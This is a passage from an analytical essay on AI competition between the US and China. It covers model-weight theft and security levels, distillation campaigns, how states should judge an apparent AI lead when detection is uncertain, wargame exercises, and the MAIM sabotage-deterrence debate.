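| Few chips, weights only | 0.4 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 20 months |
| Few chips, but also the owner's methods | 0.7 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 40 months |
| Many chips and the owner's methods | 0.9 | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 10 years |

So a single theft does lasting damage only if the thief can keep up afterwards. But if the thief keeps its access and takes a new model every six months, the owner's lead can never exceed the figure in the six-month column, so even a thief with few chips would stay within 3.6 months of the owner.

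The example leaves out two things that work in opposite directions. The thief might get only a released model while the owner uses a better one internally. If the internal model is four months ahead, the lead falls to four months instead of zero. But a stolen model that is good at AI research would speed up the thief's work and raise *p*.

An owner that does not know about the theft will misjudge its lead until it finds out. If it has correctly judged the pace of the thief in the first row, then a year later it will think its lead has grown from 12 months to 19.2, when it is really 7.2. The owner could make this 12-month error even with perfect information about the rival's chips and researchers.

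### How secure the weights are

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could resist.

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
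| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A system at the lower levels "can likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim this. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

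The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

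RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a data centre that would meet SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses one-way data links, and has engineers check the critical components with mathematical proofs. RAND says that developers could build such a centre now with proven technology, and recommends that they start on detailed designs and prototypes. Because the centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

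This is real progress since 2024, but it covers only part of the time when a model needs protection. "Inference" means running a trained model. Developers also have to protect the weights during training, while researchers experiment with them, and when customers use the model over the internet. RAND warned in its earlier study that a less secure copy elsewhere can undo all the protection around the main one. A government that moved a model into one of these centres after a year of ordinary commercial use could not rule out that someone had already copied it.

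Little public evidence shows what security level any developer has reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing." They are guessing about adoption, and those levels are not meant to stop a determined state. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, published its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July as an initial draft for comment.

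### What thieves are known to have taken

The public record contains leaked weights, stolen documents and many attempted break-ins. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks soon became public, and RAND does not attribute either to a foreign state.

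The best-documented espionage case concerns know-how. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes hundreds of documents on AI chip technology, which he wanted for a start-up in China, and like the department's account it does not mention model weights.

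In February 2026, Google's threat analysts reported seeing more attempts to copy its models through distillation, but no direct attacks on frontier models (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*).

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes much stronger claims. The report, by Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security, says that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Harris and Harris also report that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese one, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

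Their evidence comes from published reports of hacking and from interviews with more than 100 unnamed specialists, including staff at the top laboratories and former intelligence officers. The reports cover the Ding case, attempts to trick OpenAI employees into opening malicious messages, and the theft of a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' data. These show that Chinese spies and hackers target AI companies and sometimes succeed, but none describes the theft of a frontier model. A former OpenAI researcher who thought China had probably penetrated the company added that he had no direct knowledge of what its leaders were thinking.

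"Penetrated" is also a broad word. A company of thousands would count as penetrated if it had a single informant, even one without access to the weights. I find it plausible that China has informants at several American laboratories, given how much it would gain from them. The claim that states regularly steal weights is more specific, and it rests on the word of insiders whom nobody outside can question. They may be right, but their word is weaker evidence than a documented theft.

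Harris and Harris then argue that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." That would be true only if the thief had permanent access and enough compute to use what it stole. Otherwise, the owner's advantages in chips and know-how would still keep it ahead, though by less than it thinks.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some state has stolen a frontier model, and that one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 47 per cent. But the silence should not raise the estimate either, and treating it as a sign of the thieves' skill would repeat the reasoning that went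 wrong over Iraq.

States other than China could also steal a model. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also warns that developers find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use force or hacking at home. A Chinese company with a secret frontier model might therefore lose it to a foreign service or its own government.

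Fear of informants leaves American laboratories with a difficult choice about whether to employ researchers with ties to China. Harris and Harris regard such staff as a major risk, but by some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing in June 2026, where a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency described a vast Chinese campaign to steal technology. John Yang, who leads an Asian American civil rights group, asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer." A laboratory that drove away many of its best researchers would slow its own progress and take longer to regain any lead it had lost.

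### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

A developer can distill a rival's model without access to its weights, by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the stronger model can also clean up training data or grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distill their own models, and some sell tools for it. American companies and officials object to large-scale distillation without permission, through accounts that break the owner's rules.

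In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the charge in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of the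 companies' development strategy.

The agencies also write that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness." In American intelligence estimates, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, though a cybersecurity advisory may not follow that scale. Knowing about the campaigns is a much weaker charge than directing them, and the agencies do not claim in that phrase that Beijing ordered or paid for them.

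The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them came out too late to have helped train the original versions. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but they do not say so. The error, if it is one, does not undermine the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, but it is a reason not to rely on the list to explain how R1 achieved its results.

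Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Chinese AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength," according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

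The ministry had responded similarly in July, after the accusation about Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the ministry would hardly need the second if the first were convincing. It has a fair point that the technique is ordinary, but it does not answer the more specific charge about fraudulent accounts.

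### How much ability distillation transfers

Nobody outside the companies has measured well how much distillation helps. The agencies say that it makes development "significantly shorter" and cheaper, but they give no figure. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that training runs on this scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

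Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the whole set of worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 at 6.4 billion. On these numbers, even a third of the extracted total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 set. That is a large difference, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims. Companies may also have thrown away much of what they collected, and the volume does not show how much the models learned from it.

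CNAS relies mainly on indirect evidence. Well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would probably not go to this trouble unless it helped them. A Chinese researcher has urged the country's AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". Epoch AI found, in limited measurements of publicly available models, that distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular benchmarks. Chinese models also do better on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which would make sense if distillation transferred those skills most easily. But CNAS acknowledges that Chinese developers might instead have worked harder on the skills that customers pay for.

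Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, a company accused of distillation, came close to the best American models on benchmarks, but Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were noticeably better to use, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Some critics suspected that Moonshot had trained the model to do well on benchmarks. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have had the same model, with no gap in quality. It is still unknown how much of K3's ability came from Fable 5 and how much from Moonshot's engineers.

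Distillation probably keeps Chinese companies closer behind American ones than they would otherwise be. It is unlikely to put them ahead, because each new round has to wait for a better American model. It also cannot copy a model that outsiders cannot query. If a company keeps a model internal for three months before release, and a rival then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them, distillation alone would leave the rival at least six months behind. Stealing the weights could eliminate that lead.

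The campaigns are also mild evidence against the claim that China regularly steals frontier weights. Moonshot and the others allegedly paid for subscriptions and used networks of intermediaries to access American models. A company with the weights could have generated all the answers it wanted on its own chips without anyone noticing, so these companies probably did not have them. But Chinese intelligence services might have stolen weights without sharing them, so this is little evidence about whether a secret government project has them.

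### Which would surprise the victim more

Distillation leaves records on the victim's own computers. Anthropic traced some of the accounts used for distillation to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A model's owner sees only part of this activity, because customers can also reach the model through cloud companies that promise to keep their questions private. But the owner can usually tell that something is happening and roughly which skills the other side wants.

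A model's owner can also interfere with attempts to copy it. The September advisory recommends that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altering answers is deception in the intelligence sense, since the rival would train its model on material that the owner had deliberately made less useful. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to guard against this.

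Visible distillation can still lead to surprise, because observers can know that a rival is copying without knowing how good its next model will be. In July, Fortune (2026) carried a report that Kimi K3 had surprised the American technology industry, five months after Anthropic publicly named Moonshot. But Moonshot released K3 and let anyone test it, so the surprise was over within days.

Stealing a model's weights would cause a much greater surprise than copying its capabilities. The rival's capabilities would jump in a day, with no unusual customer traffic and perhaps no other sign. A government that stole a model would have good reason to hide the theft, because an owner who learned of it would tighten security and change any system whose weaknesses the model had helped to find. Published comparisons cover only released models, so they would still show the gap that existed before the theft.

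If the owner discovered the theft, it would be much less uncertain about what the thief had. Intelligence services usually struggle to judge the quality of a rival's secret weapon, but the owner of a stolen model has already tested it thoroughly and knows what it can do. The owner would still need to find out how many copies the thief could run and how much the thief had improved the model since.

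## When a state can safely act on an apparent lead

An apparent lead is the advantage a state believes it has, judging from what it can see of its rival. A state that does not know a rival has stolen its best model will still believe it is ahead. It could make the same mistake if the rival has a hidden data centre or a strong unreleased model. Acting on an apparent lead can mean making threats in a crisis or trying to gain dominance that no rival can undo.

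Acting on a lead can also mean slowing down. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to stay well ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead and spend longer on making AI safe, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A state that slows down because it wrongly believes it is ahead may let its rival pull ahead.

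The reasoning behind such decisions has four steps:

1. We see no rival programme equal to ours.
2. If there were one, we would probably see it.
3. So our lead is real.
4. So we may act on it.

### What finding nothing shows

Whether a state appears to be ahead depends on what analysts count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

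Paper filters revealed the first Soviet atomic test, but nothing similar is likely to reveal the first deployment of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Neither side is likely to know when the threshold has been crossed, and people may take some time to agree that it has.

Analysts therefore need to put a number on "probably". Suppose they estimate a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden program equal to their own state's, and think a search would find such a program 70 per cent of the time. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a hidden program, and the search would find 14 of them and miss six. Assuming no false alarms, it would find nothing in the other 80. A hidden program would therefore exist in six of the 86 cases where the search found nothing, so finding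 nothing reduces the risk from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

A search that succeeds only 30 per cent of the time would miss 14 of the 20. It would find nothing 94 times, leaving a risk of about 15 per cent.

Finding nothing is therefore evidence for the third step, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, that the absence of publicly disclosed breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", because other countries would keep them secret. If a rival would never announce its success, waiting for an announcement has almost no chance of detecting it, so hearing none leaves the estimate at 20 per cent.

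The 20 per cent is the hardest number to justify. We cannot estimate it from famous surprises, because writers chose those cases for being surprises. Evidence about the rival's aims helps a little. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds a messy, still-developing mix of Chinese approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

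Those are reasons to choose a lower number, but a state with a secret programme would also want to look uninterested, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the germ-weapons treaty. An analyst might reasonably start anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. After the better search finds nothing, that range falls to 3 to 17 per cent.

### Adding the stakes

Whether a 7 per cent risk is acceptable depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. Suppose that acting on a real lead is worth 100 points and acting on a false one is worth −500, because the state finds itself in a confrontation with an equal. Waiting or bargaining is worth 60 either way. If *q* is the chance that a hidden equal exists, acting is better when

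100 × (1 − *q*) − 500 × *q* > 60

which is true only when *q* is below 40/600, or about 6.7 per cent. After the better search, acting is worth 58 points and waiting is worth 60, so the state should wait, but only just. After the weaker search, acting is worth 11 points and the choice is easy.

The table changes one number at a time in the case with the better search.

| Change | Risk of a hidden equal | Acting pays below | Better choice |
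|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | Wait |
| Search succeeds 72% of the time, not 70% | 6.5% | 6.7% | Act |
| Starting estimate 19%, not 20% | 6.6% | 6.7% | Act |
| A false lead is worth −450, not −500 | 7.0% | 7.3% | Act |
| Waiting is worth 55, not 60 | 7.0% | 7.5% | Act |
| A false lead is worth −1,000, not −500 | 7.0% | 3.6% | Wait |

No intelligence service can tell a 70 per cent chance of detection from a 72 per cent one. An official who wanted to act could reverse the answer by adjusting any one of four numbers by a tenth or less, and nobody could prove the adjustment wrong.

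A safer rule is to act only if acting looks better across the whole plausible range of starting estimates. If the starting estimate could be as high as 40 per cent, the search would have to succeed about 89 per cent of the time for acting to be the better choice. The published evidence on hidden AI sites does not support a success rate close to that for a site a tenth the size of the largest commercial ones.

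### Detection methods that fail together

Several methods can raise the chance of detection, but often by less than it seems, because they may not fail independently. Suppose a service starts with a 20 per cent risk that a rival has a hidden programme, and has three methods that would each detect such a programme half the time. If the methods do fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Finding nothing then lowers the risk to about 3 per cent, and the state can act on its lead.

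Now suppose that half of all hidden programmes are careless and half are well concealed. Each method finds a careless one 90 per cent of the time and a well-concealed one 10 per cent of the time, so it still finds half of all hidden programmes. But all three methods will miss a well-concealed programme 73 per cent of the time. They therefore miss about 36 per cent of all hidden programmes, which leaves a risk of 8.4 per cent, so the state should wait. Even six methods of this kind would leave a risk of 6.2 per cent, about twice what three independent ones would leave.

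Methods for finding AI programmes probably fail in the same cases. Satellite pictures, chip records and electricity data are all used to detect large sites, and a rival that needs less compute can escape all three. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly criticises relying on compute, chips and data centres, and recommends also tracking new algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data. An informant inside a laboratory would add more assurance than another satellite, because an insider could see the work even in a small building.

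### What a real lead allows

The fourth step can fail even if the first three are sound, because a lead in AI does not by itself give a state power over others. CNAS argues that the first country to build AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Modern War Institute similarly points out that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy.

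Some writers expect far more from AI, up to a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a state get its way in everything indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that this would be difficult because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions at once.

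A rival might attack anyway if it feared a decisive advantage enough, even without knowing that one was possible. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that governments might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

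The worked example shows how little of this risk a state can tolerate. Suppose the lead is certainly real, but acting on it brings a 10 per cent chance of a war that would also lose the state 500 points. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 points, less than waiting. Better intelligence about the rival's programme would not change that. Acting is better than waiting only if the combined risk from hidden equals and frightened rivals is below about 6.7 per cent. If the risk of a hidden equal is already 4 per cent, the chance of war has to stay below 2.8 per cent.

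Patell and Guest suggest lowering the risk of war through restraint, a believable commitment not to threaten other countries' survival even with AI that would make it easy. A public promise would put the leading state's reputation at stake, and changes to its institutions or AI systems could make the promise harder to break. The main difficulties they see are that the gains from breaking a promise might be enormous once a state had overwhelming power, and that its intentions might change along with its leaders. Restraint is therefore least believable where the lead is largest and most certain. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible needs much less reassurance, so a state with a small or uncertain lead should find restraint easier.

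### Paralysis, delay and prototypes

The rule does not require a state to be certain that it has no hidden equal. One is always possible, so a state that waited for certainty would never act. If the search would find a hidden equal 90 per cent of the time if there were one, finding nothing leaves a 2.4 per cent risk that one exists, and acting is worth 85 points against 60 for waiting.

A state can also choose a smaller action, such as making demands that it can later drop. Suppose this action is worth 80 points if the lead is real and −50 if it is false.

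| Option | If the lead is real | If the lead is false | Best when the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold action | 100 | −500 | Below 4.3% |
| Limited action | 80 | −50 | 4.3% to 15.4% |
| Wait or bargain | 60 | 60 | Above 15.4% |

The limited action is the best choice after either search, though only narrowly after the weaker one. It is also much less sensitive to small errors in the estimates, at least after the better search.

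A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can still prepare for the worst. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that Washington should plan now for severe crises, because past governments foresaw the trends behind events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine but did not plan for their most difficult forms. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures that avoid strategic disaster and keep options open whatever course AGI takes.

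The second objection is that the lead may disappear while the state waits. This worry is serious if AI starts to do AI research by itself, because a short head start could then matter a great deal. The state should account for it by assigning a lower value to waiting. If waiting is worth 40 points instead of 60, acting is better at any risk below 10 per cent, so the choice after the better search changes from waiting to acting. After the weaker search, acting would be better only if waiting were worth less than 11 points.

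Delay can also be worthwhile if the state uses it to search. Suppose a state has done only the weaker search, and more time would raise the total chance of detection from 30 to 90 per cent. If it still found nothing, it could act at a risk of 2.4 per cent. If it found a hidden equal, it would wait or bargain and get 60 points. Searching first is worth an average of 82 points across both outcomes, so the state should accept the delay if it would lose fewer than 22 points by waiting. If the apparent lead is false, the state has no lead to lose. Postponing the decision without searching brings none of the benefit of a search.

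The third objection is that a hidden laboratory prototype is not a usable force. The first Soviet bomb and Sputnik both came years before the forces that Americans feared. If the same is true of AI, a state that confronts a rival that has a hidden prototype might lose 300 points instead of 500. Acting would then be worthwhile at any risk below 10 per cent.

This objection has some merit, but it also applies to the leader, whose best model may be a prototype that its armed forces have not learned to use. A real lead is then worth less than 100 points. If it is worth 80, and a false lead −300, acting is worthwhile only below 5.3 per cent, a stricter limit than before. AI also moves from the laboratory into use faster than a bomb or missile, at least for work on computers. The objection is more convincing for weapons that someone still has to build.

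### How people decide in exercises

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions in its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants discuss a crisis and recommend what the president should do. Rich Girven, writing for the project, says the exercises aim to bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative field of policy. The scenarios he names include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency with a simulated meeting of the president's most senior security advisers.

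*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted government support because, it said, it had reached AGI. They had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were technically believable. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

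Their answers to that last question strongly influenced what they recommended. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously participants considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

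In the worked example, if officials think that acting on a real lead is worth 300 points instead of 100, they should act at any risk below 30 per cent, and even the weaker search would be enough. A belief about what AGI could do can therefore justify acting on very poor intelligence about the rival. Participants in the exercise did not have to live with the results, so their behaviour is only suggestive, but a real government would also have to decide how much AGI was worth before anyone had seen it used.

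In another exercise, a game called Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams representing governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Teams playing governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). These attacks show that players found the option tempting, but not how often real governments would attack, because the designers built the game around an AI race.

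CNAS divides the competition into four phases, each with different choices and risks: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur if AGI does not arrive at one clear and observable moment. This problem would be worst if a rival had secretly built AGI too, because the government that believed it alone had AGI would be planning for the third phase after the fourth had begun.

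Two of CNAS's recommendations depend heavily on knowing the phase. One is that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and the other is that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, similarly urges advance planning for a surprise in which China gets ahead. Such planning could help officials decide beforehand how much evidence they would need, which is hard to do calmly during a crisis. CNAS also recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of what frontier models can do, which both plans would need.

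### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing such leads would stop either side from acting on one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert interference, go on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of preventing a rival's success rather than punishing an attack after it happens.

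That difference makes MAIM depend far more on intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A state needs spies to know what a foreign laboratory is about to achieve, but not to know that a nuclear attack has hit it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a regime could be stable only if each side had both enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published the essay that takes this objection furthest. It gives an example of each kind of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and not respond. Fear of a sudden breakthrough could also make each side want to strike first.

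A frightened government might accept many such mistakes. If it followed the earlier rule for raising alarms and thought a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it would attack whenever the probability that the threat was real exceeded 10 per cent. Among targets just above that threshold, almost nine in ten would be innocent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose to reduce the danger through agreed escalation steps, talks about what each side will not tolerate, and inspections. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. In the game-theory model of the race in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, both countries would grow most by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. But this does not show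 that MAIM would make the situation stable, since its own red line is very hard to observe.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as a red line. This would happen inside a developer's ordinary data centres, using chips that also serve customers or run experiments. METR needed internal data and staff interviews to measure even a partial speed-up at Anthropic, and a foreign government would not have these. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, likewise calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

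Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down. A vague line can deter when crossing it is obvious, and it works much less well when the state that made the threat may not learn of the crossing.

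The two sides also disagree about how long recursion would take. Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. The speed also matters to the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. A gap of months could be very large if recursion is fast, while slower recursion would give rivals more time to notice and catch up.

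The threat of sabotage would also give the leader a new reason to hide its progress. According to AI Frontiers, the leader would spread false information to make its progress look smaller than it is. A rival would then find it even harder to see that progress clearly enough to deter the leader.

Security creates a similar conflict, because a data centre built to keep thieves from the weights would also keep out the spies and saboteurs that MAIM relies on. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A leader that took this advice would leave its models easier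 to steal. Inspections could ease the conflict by letting a rival check what a site was doing without getting near the weights, but both governments would first have to agree to them.
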